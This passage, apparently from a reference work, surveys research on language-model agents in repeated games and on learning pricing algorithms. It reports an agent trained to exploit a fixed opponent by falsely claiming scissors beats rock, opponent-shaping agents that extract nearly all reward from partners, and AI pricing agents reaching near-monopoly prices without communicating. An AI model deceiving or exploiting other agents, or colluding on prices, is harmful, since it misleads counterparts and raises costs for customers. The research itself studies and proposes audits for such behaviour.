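Loftin and colleagues' newcomer studies how a population plays before joining it. A language model starts with similar knowledge, because its training text is full of human bargaining, promises and retaliation, along with many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Like Weis and colleagues' agents, it can adapt during a game without further training. Each move depends on the text in its prompt, which can include a record of earlier rounds.

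### What the designer can set

| Intervention | What it does | Part of the learning scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Teaches the model to predict text | Starting point |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teaches it to imitate example replies | Starting point |
| Reinforcement learning in games | Makes well-rewarded moves more likely | Objective, update rule, exploration and training partners |
| Prompt | Gives the rules, a goal and perhaps a record of play | Objective and update rule within one conversation |

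The prompt is the least obvious part of an agent's learning scheme. In a game played once, the agent learns nothing, so the prompt only helps to determine its strategy. In a repeated game, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the prompt together act as an update rule by determining how each move depends on earlier ones. Showing an agent the last forty rounds instead of the last two therefore changes its learning scheme. A designer who buys access to a finished model inherits the rest of the scheme from the company that trained it.

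*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered language models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models did at least as well as the best of these strategies, including tit for tat. They responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy, but adapted less well than people.

A model that adapts quickly to its opponent may do so by defecting. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a model playing an opponent that always cooperates. Once the model had identified the opponent's strategy in its reasoning, it became much more likely to defect, which is the best response to such an opponent.

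### How ready-made models play

Many studies observe finished models without training them further. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource that runs out if they take too much, as with the fishery in the Kant-Q experiments. Only the largest models of the time ever managed the resource sustainably, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication between the agents was important to success.

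Later studies used the same simulation. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt that tells each agent the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. This gives the agents part of the reasoning about identical behaviour that Kant-Q agents have to learn. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies agents that govern themselves.

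In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how newer models played four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points. In games played once, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B nearly always defected. Only the older GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

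They then changed the games in ways that make cooperation an equilibrium. Players could meet repeatedly, see a new partner's record, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign a contract that transferred points between them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

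| Change to the game | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their records | 0.32 | not tested |
| New partners, with their records and those of their past partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Universal defection is also an equilibrium in every row, so theory alone does not predict these differences. The models' tendencies determined which equilibrium, if any, they approached. More information about new partners led to less cooperation.

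The last column is encouraging for cases with several designers, because users' selfish choices between models increased cooperation whenever repetition, a mediator or a contract was available. But the users could choose among only six general-purpose models. As with LOLA's learning game, the result might change if somebody built an agent to exploit the others.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested models on the stag hunt, where GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to play the better equilibrium even though both players prefer it.

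Other tests have found much larger differences between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over four generations of OpenAI models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's. These figures include repeated games, which may partly explain why they differ from the near-universal defection in Tewolde and colleagues' one-round games. A designer who replaces a model with its successor may therefore get an agent that cooperates much more or much less.

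### Longer records and post-training

Showing an agent more past rounds can make cooperation collapse, even though a longer record should help it recognise a cooperative partner. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99.1 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it was shown one past round, but in only 25.3 per cent when it was shown eighty. Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout almost always cooperated, whatever the length of the record.

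In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for the training stage at which a longer record of past rounds starts to lower cooperation more. They compared versions of seven open model families after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and saw either the last two or the last forty rounds. Across six games, seeing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after the final stage.

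Liu and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop may be responsible. An agent that defects after its partner does adds another defection to the record both see. If neither readily returns to cooperation, each gives the other more reasons to defect.

The pretrained models also cooperated more overall. In a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with forty visible rounds, they cooperated about 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for the models from the final stage. The pretrained models' rate hardly changed when the benefit to the other players fell from 2.4 to 1.1 times the cost, so their choices may simply have depended little on the payoffs. Their higher rate therefore does not necessarily mean that pretraining produces better cooperators.

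A test with a single decision can miss these effects. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player makes a sacrifice. On average, the final-stage models volunteered 2.7 points more often than the supervised ones in a single round, but 7.3 points less often in repeated play with forty visible rounds. The size of the shift varied widely between families, but its direction was the same in all seven.

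### ShapeLLM

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) studies what happens when agents train on the results of their games, which observing finished models cannot show. It uses ShapeLLM, a method that adapts the idea behind M-FOS (described earlier) to language models. In ShapeLLM, one agent learns to influence another agent's training.

1. In each trial, the two agents play five games in parallel, each with five episodes of 20 rounds.
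2. The naive learner sees the payoffs and the previous round's moves. After each episode, it updates its weights to increase its payoff per episode.
3. The shaper also sees how often each outcome has occurred so far in the trial. This count carries over between episodes, so it contains evidence of how the partner's play is changing.
4. The shaper updates its weights only after the whole trial, to increase its total payoff over all five episodes.

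Both agents were copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, trained with PPO. Each move was a single token, such as the letter C or D. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
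| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma here has the same payoffs as elsewhere in this reference. The fixed extorter described earlier earned 3.4 and left its partner with 1.8, but this shaper took nearly all of the reward. Its partner could have earned more by always defecting, which guarantees at least 1, so the pair did not end in an equilibrium. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady, and then withdrew most of what remained. By then, the partner may have been defecting too rarely to learn that defection earned more. If so, a partner that explored more might have learned to defect.

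In Matching Pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Two naive learners broke about even, while the shaper won almost every round. In this version of Chicken, if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. Two naive learners always reached one of the two equilibria in which one goes straight and the other swerves, but the shaper reliably reached the one in which it went straight.

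The stag hunt shows a benign use of the same method. In this version, two hare hunters get only 1 each, so hunting stag is the better choice if the partner hunts stag more than half the time, rather than more than three-quarters of the time as in the earlier example. Even so, 90 per cent of the naive pairs ended up hunting hare. With a shaper, all the runs ended with both agents hunting stag.

In the last game, the shaper gets 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, while its partner's payoffs stay the same. The partner could still gain by defecting against a cooperator, but the pair learned to cooperate. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs. In that version's equilibrium, the shaper cooperates while its partner defects, as happened earlier to a prosocial agent with a selfish partner.

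The shapers also succeeded against partners that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. But Garcia Segura and colleagues tuned the shaper's training settings separately for different games and partners, and tested each shaper with the partner it had trained with. A lone designer may not be able to do either. The researchers also did not pair two shapers, so the results do not show what would happen if both designers used the method.

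### Ordinary reinforcement learning and Advantage Alignment

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which both agents used GRPO, an ordinary learning rule that compares the results of several attempts and makes the better ones more likely. Each agent learned from its own rewards while playing copies of itself.

The agents played three games. The first was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the moves had the neutral labels A and B. In the second, agents divided items that they valued differently. The third, Trust-and-Split, required communication. Each agent privately received rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand valued each of ten coins at 10 instead of 1. The agents each sent one message and then stated how many coins they wanted.

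Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated somewhat at first but stopped during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then tried to keep every coin.

Piche and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, whose formula appears in the section on simulations. They estimated how good an action was by grouping games that had the same random events, such as the same hands, and comparing each result with the average of the others in its group. This removed much of the noise due to luck. They also had the agent play half its training games against older versions of itself, so that it would not adapt only to its latest version.

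The table shows an agent's average reward per round in Trust-and-Split, depending on its partner. The greedy agents were trained with GRPO on their own rewards, and the cooperative agents were trained with GRPO on the sum of both players' rewards. All were versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

| Agent | Greedy partner | Cooperative partner | Advantage Alignment partner |
|---|---|---|---|
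| **Greedy** | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| **Cooperative** | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

If we treat the table as a learning game between two designers, it resembles a stag hunt. A designer does best with Advantage Alignment if the other designer uses it, and slightly better with a greedy agent if the other agent is greedy. Of these two options, Advantage Alignment is the better choice if the designer thinks the other is more than about 10 per cent likely to use it. Two purely cooperative agents earn the most in total, but each designer could gain a little by switching to a greedy agent.

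Piche and colleagues always paired agents from training runs with the same random seed. The 41.6 therefore comes from self-play, and is little evidence of how agents would do if two designers trained them separately. It is also an average over eight Advantage Alignment runs, two of which ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 46. With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3 to 65 per cent.

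Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to exploit a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, set to use little reasoning, the new agent began to gain an advantage after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Training such an exploiter took about 56 hours on one graphics processor. GPT-5 Nano was vulnerable too, although that test had only one run. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because exploitation brought no benefit.

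The method does not yet work reliably with other models. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires access to both agents' rewards, though the finished agent does not need them. A single designer can easily supply this information, but rival companies might not share it.

### Familiar games, wording and model size

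Language models have probably read about the standard games, so a good score may reflect recall instead of calculation. Hiding a game's name may not be enough, because a model could recognise the payoffs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses a stricter test, running each game in its usual form, then with a new story, then with different numbers, and finally with payoffs that make the textbook result unprofitable. In the last version of the repeated dilemma, cooperation always earns a higher payoff. A model should change its behaviour in this version if it calculates from the payoffs, but not if it recalls the textbook answer.

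Even when the payoffs stay the same, move labels that mean nothing in the game can also change where agents start and, through that, the outcome. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, untrained Gemma cooperated in the first round with probability 0.60 when the moves were labelled H and K, but only 0.12 when they were labelled I and X. In Chicken, changing one naive learner's labels changed which equilibrium the pair reached. With the original letters, 80 per cent of runs favoured its partner, but with the new ones, every run favoured the learner itself.

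Other changes that are irrelevant in game theory also affect how models play. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number changes how often models cooperate, and that the effect depends on the model and the language of the prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) finds that results also depend on how the prompt frames the game and presents past rounds. Results from a single prompt are therefore weak evidence about a model's general behaviour, even over thousands of runs.

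ShapeLLM's results with a 2-billion-parameter model may not hold for the larger models that companies deploy either. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters cooperated 2 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters always cooperated. Size alone does not explain such differences, since Tewolde and colleagues found that much more capable models defected.

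### From training games to other tasks

Designers also need trained habits to carry over to situations that look different. Piche and colleagues found that telling a model to play tit for tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in the two games about dividing items. A strategy that is easy to state for two moves may be hard to apply when an agent has to decide what counts as cooperation.

Some evidence suggests that training on one game can transfer to other settings. *You Only Align Once* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-14B only on the Red-Black Game, a relative of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and then placed 100 copies in Sugarscape, a simulated society with trade. Every agent was prompted to exploit others, but 91.5 per cent of trades succeeded, compared with 21.6 per cent for untrained copies. In another test, adding a trained Llama agent to a group of untrained ones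 raised cooperation from 62.7 to 97.0 per cent.

This suggests that fine-tuning can outweigh a later prompt, which would help a single designer who wants every user's agent to cooperate. It does not show that the agents can protect themselves from exploitation, because all 100 agents in the Sugarscape test had the same training and none faced an agent trained to exploit it.

Rewarding agents only for winning may not teach them the skills that winning seems to require. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models on games where players must work out one another's hidden roles. Rewarding only wins did not reliably improve this ability, because the final result gives little information about which earlier moves helped. Adding rewards for reading and influencing other players worked better.

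The choice of test opponent can also make a trained agent look more capable than it is. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) describes a model trained against a frozen copy of itself in a game between a seeker and a hider. Over 50 rounds, the trained model won about 27 points against a simple strategy that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, but lost about 11 points against GPT-5.4.

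## Evidence from deployed pricing algorithms

Many sellers use software that sets their prices and learns from the results. Rival sellers may each choose a different program, so pricing is the main case in which learning agents from several designers already interact in real markets. An equilibrium with high prices is good for the sellers but bad for their customers.

### What high prices cost customers

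Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up a simulated market that later researchers have often reused. Two sellers offer similar products, and each unit costs 1 to supply. Both set their prices at the same time in every round. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the share of potential customers who buy from the first seller is

e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1].

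The 1 in the denominator stands for buying neither product. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how much customers gain from being able to buy at these prices, calculated with the standard formula for this kind of demand. All figures are per potential customer.

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.715 |
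| First charges 1.66, second 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 | 0.458 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.327 |

The first row shows the Nash equilibrium when the sellers meet only once. The last row shows the prices that a monopolist owning both products would choose. The sellers face a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prefers the monopoly prices to the competitive ones, but if its rival charges the monopoly price of 1.925, a seller earns most by charging about 1.66.

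Moving from competitive to monopoly prices raises the sellers' combined profit by 0.23 and leaves customers worse off by 0.39. Total payoff is therefore higher at monopoly prices if only the sellers count, but lower if customers count too. Pareto efficiency does not settle which outcome is better, because the sellers prefer monopoly prices and the customers prefer competitive ones. A designer who works for a seller has reason to want the monopoly equilibrium, which a regulator would want to prevent.

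### Q-learning sellers

Calvano and colleagues gave each of two sellers a naive Q-learner that could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each agent remembered both prices from the previous round, so it kept estimates for 225 situations. It started by choosing at random and explored less over time. A run ended once neither agent had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

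They measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 at monopoly prices. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average gain was between 0.7 and 0.9. In the combination they studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Nobody had told the agents to collude, and they could not communicate.

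Memory alone does not explain these high prices, because naive learners usually ended up defecting in the repeated dilemmas described earlier, even when they could react to the previous round. Memory does seem to be necessary here, since agents without it earned little more than competitive profits. So did agents with a discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95.

Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices up by forcing one agent, after both had settled on their strategies, to undercut its rival for a single round. Both agents then went back to their learned strategies. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the deviating agent's discounted profit in more than 95 per cent of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish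 undercutting and then return to high prices.

### Punishment or incomplete learning

Economists often reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Two sellers might also charge high prices because they have not discovered that undercutting would be profitable. Customers lose the same amount in both cases, but a regulator may need a different remedy for each.

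Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and saw the same price war after a forced price cut. They then froze the agents' strategies and ran further tests.

- **A forced price increase.** When one agent raised its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had found this earlier.
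- **Other starting points.** In 914 pairs, the agents returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible situation. They would therefore have returned after any disturbance, whether or not it was a defection.
- **A partner that really punishes.** When the agents met a grim trigger strategy that started out cooperating, 77 per cent undercut it within four rounds and set off permanent punishment.
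- **The best possible deviation.** A single undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But an agent that planned all its prices around its rival's fixed reactions could have raised its discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average.

The last test is the most damaging to the punishment account. Both agents were playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs, so nearly all the others had settled on high prices without reaching a Nash equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues reported that both agents played best responses in about half of their runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check tested only one price change at a time, with the rest of the agent's strategy held fixed.

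The main agents also trained for a fixed two million rounds instead of until their strategies stopped changing. When five more pairs trained under the original stopping rule, the best deviation still gained 10.4 per cent. Insufficient training therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although five pairs is a small sample.

Calvano and colleagues had argued that the return to the old prices was not purely mechanical. After a small forced cut, both agents went even lower before recovering, which looks more like punishment. But each agent learns a separate response for each of 225 situations and rarely visits most of them once exploration fades, so there is no reason to expect even a mechanical return to be smooth.

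High prices can also persist when agents don't remember their rival's moves. Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) traces this to the way agents update their estimates of what each price earns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, cooperation can represent charging a high price. Suppose both agents have charged the high price only when the other did too, so each values it at 3. If both then switch to the low price, each earns 1 a round, and their estimates for the low price fall towards 1. Their estimates for the high price stay at 3 because they are not using it. Both therefore return to the high price, probably at about the same time, since they learned from the same events.

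The agents stop returning to the high price if each also updates its estimate for the price it did not charge, using what that price would have earned. Against a rival's low price, the high price would have earned 0. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes simulations by Asker and colleagues in which high prices also resulted from updating only the chosen action. A programmer might choose this part of the update rule for purely technical reasons, but it can determine whether customers face high prices.

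Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that chance can also determine which price learning agents settle on. Their agents start with all estimates at zero. If they happen to charge the same high price in every round of exploration, they never learn what undercutting would earn, and they keep charging that price after exploration ends. They can get stuck at the competitive price in the same way. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of getting stuck at the high price, but the bound can be tiny. With two sellers and 15 prices, the chance that both pick a given price in the first round alone is 1 in 225. Chica and colleagues also identify estimates that would produce a grim trigger strategy, so Q-learning can lead agents to punish undercutting as well as to remain ignorant of what it would earn.

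Other design choices also affect prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200 without training the agents for longer, average prices fell from 64 to 23 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. Wang and Wu's collusion theorem does not cover Q-learners.

### Language models that set prices

Q-learners are slow to settle. With typical settings, the agents of Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 rounds, which would take eight years at one price change every five minutes. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also points out that there is no evidence that sellers commonly use Q-learning.

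Language models avoid the long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in much the same market. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, and wrote down plans for its next turn. The instructions told it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or saying that the competitor was a computer program.

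Fish and colleagues compared two prompts in 21 runs each. The first repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to try risky or aggressive prices and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. The information about sales does not explain the difference, because agents with the first prompt gave the same information when asked.

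Agents given the first prompt wrote more often in their plans about avoiding price wars, though few sentences in either group's plans mentioned price wars at all. To test whether such statements affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so the sentence influenced its choice. This is stronger evidence that plans affect prices than a correlation between what agents write and what they charge.

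Fish and colleagues also found high prices when the two sellers used different kinds of pricing agents. Prices were high again when the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2, so greater capability did not make the agents compete harder.

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which language models acting as firms sold several goods and came to specialise in different ones without communicating directly.

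These results complicate the search for training methods that make language models cooperative. Developers may want an agent in a social dilemma to avoid retaliation and look for outcomes that suit both players. But if a seller's agent behaves this way toward a rival seller, its cooperation will raise prices.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. German petrol stations have to disclose their prices, so the researchers had detailed price records. Learning software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but no public record shows which ones bought it. In a shorter article with the same title, Clark and Ershov (2023) explain how the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in four aspects of a station's behaviour:

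- how many times a day it changed its price;
- how quickly it responded to competitors;
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil;
- how strongly it responded to local weather.

For each station and each measure, they found the week with the clearest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures had breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

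Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy software just when its local market is changing. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted whether a station would adopt from the share of its brand's stations that had, because a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for the software regardless of local conditions. This approach would fail if headquarters changed other parts of their pricing policy at the same time.

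Estimated this way, adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average, but not at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Margins in those markets were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had adopted.

This pattern suggests that adoption weakened competition. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, we would expect stations without competitors, and single adopters in small markets, to gain as well. Adopters in markets where every station had the software also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price. Their response to price increases did not change, whereas the Q-learners of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso started a price war after either a cut or an increase.

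Matching price cuts could be learned punishment, but someone could also have programmed the rule directly, and software that reacts quickly can raise prices without learning anything. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. Assad and colleagues had only the prices, not the programs or their training, so they could not distinguish between these explanations. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) cites Assad and colleagues as saying that the software uses deep neural networks, so results about Q-learning with small tables may not apply to it.

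They also could not tell whether competing stations used the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If local rivals shared a supplier, the market had a single designer, even though it appeared to have several. A shared supplier could also pass information between its customers. In lawsuits from 2022 and 2023, tenants accused the American company RealPage of helping landlords coordinate rents in this way. Those accusations concern a common intermediary, not separate agents that learned to coordinate by themselves.

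The German study is less controlled than a simulation, but it shows that the choice of pricing software can matter in real markets. Margins changed after firms adopted programs to set prices more efficiently, and Clark and Ershov knew of no direct evidence that any brand or software company had behaved anticompetitively. Designers and buyers of pricing software can affect which outcome a market reaches without intending to.

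More recent evidence covers more industries but is less informative about the cause. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which finds that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This alone does not show whether competition weakened or the firms just got better at setting prices.

### Testing pricing agents

Competition law in most countries forbids agreements between sellers, but not high prices that they reach separately. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a seller's algorithm and test it in a simulated market. Clark and Ershov propose testing algorithms before sellers use them, and flagging those that respond to price cuts with trigger strategies.

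A forced price cut would be a poor test by itself, because it produces the same pattern whether or not agents have learned to deter undercutting. Testing one agent with unfamiliar partners could also miss the problem. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen agents from different runs, prices fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. The agents' ability to raise prices together did not carry over to new partners. An authority would therefore have to test the combinations of agents that actually meet in the market.

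This fragility suggests breaking up established pairs by retraining the agents or bringing in new competitors. Calvano and colleagues found that this remedy works only temporarily if the agents keep learning. When pairs were rematched, their profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, but they recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

### Requiring low regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang have proposed auditing sellers for a no-regret property. In the market above, two sellers that both charge 1.925 earn 0.337 each. Against the same rival prices, each could have earned 0.412 by charging 1.66, so each has a regret of about 0.07 a round. Neither has any regret at the competitive prices. Regret ignores how a partner would respond, which Shoham and colleagues objected to. This is an advantage in an audit, because a seller cannot excuse a high price by saying that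 undercutting would have started a price war.

The audit should use swap regret, because two agents without ordinary regret could still do well by raising and lowering their prices together, as agents can with their claims in the Traveler's Dilemma. The auditor also needs enough data to estimate what the seller would have earned at other prices, so an algorithm that rarely tries other prices may be hard to clear.

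Requiring only some sellers to use no-regret algorithms would not be enough to keep prices competitive. If one seller uses such an algorithm and the other always charges 1.65, the first learns to charge about 1.55 and earns 0.300, while the second earns 0.237. Both earn more than the 0.223 they would each earn under competition, and the customers' gain falls from 0.715 to 0.602. This happens without any threat, because the second seller never reacts to the first. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), by Arunachaleswaran and others, proves more generally that prices can stay high when one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other optimises against it.

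An audit of both sellers could catch the one with the fixed price, but only if it flagged regret as small as about 0.02. That seller could have earned 0.256, about 0.02 more than it did, by charging about 1.51 against its rival's price of 1.55. Two sellers at the monopoly price would each have regret of about 0.07.

The result also depends on what the auditor believes about costs. The monopoly price is 1.925 when each unit costs 1, but the same price would be the competitive equilibrium if each unit cost 1.53. Two sellers charging 1.925 would therefore appear to have no regret if they convinced the auditor that their unit cost was 1.53 rather than 1.
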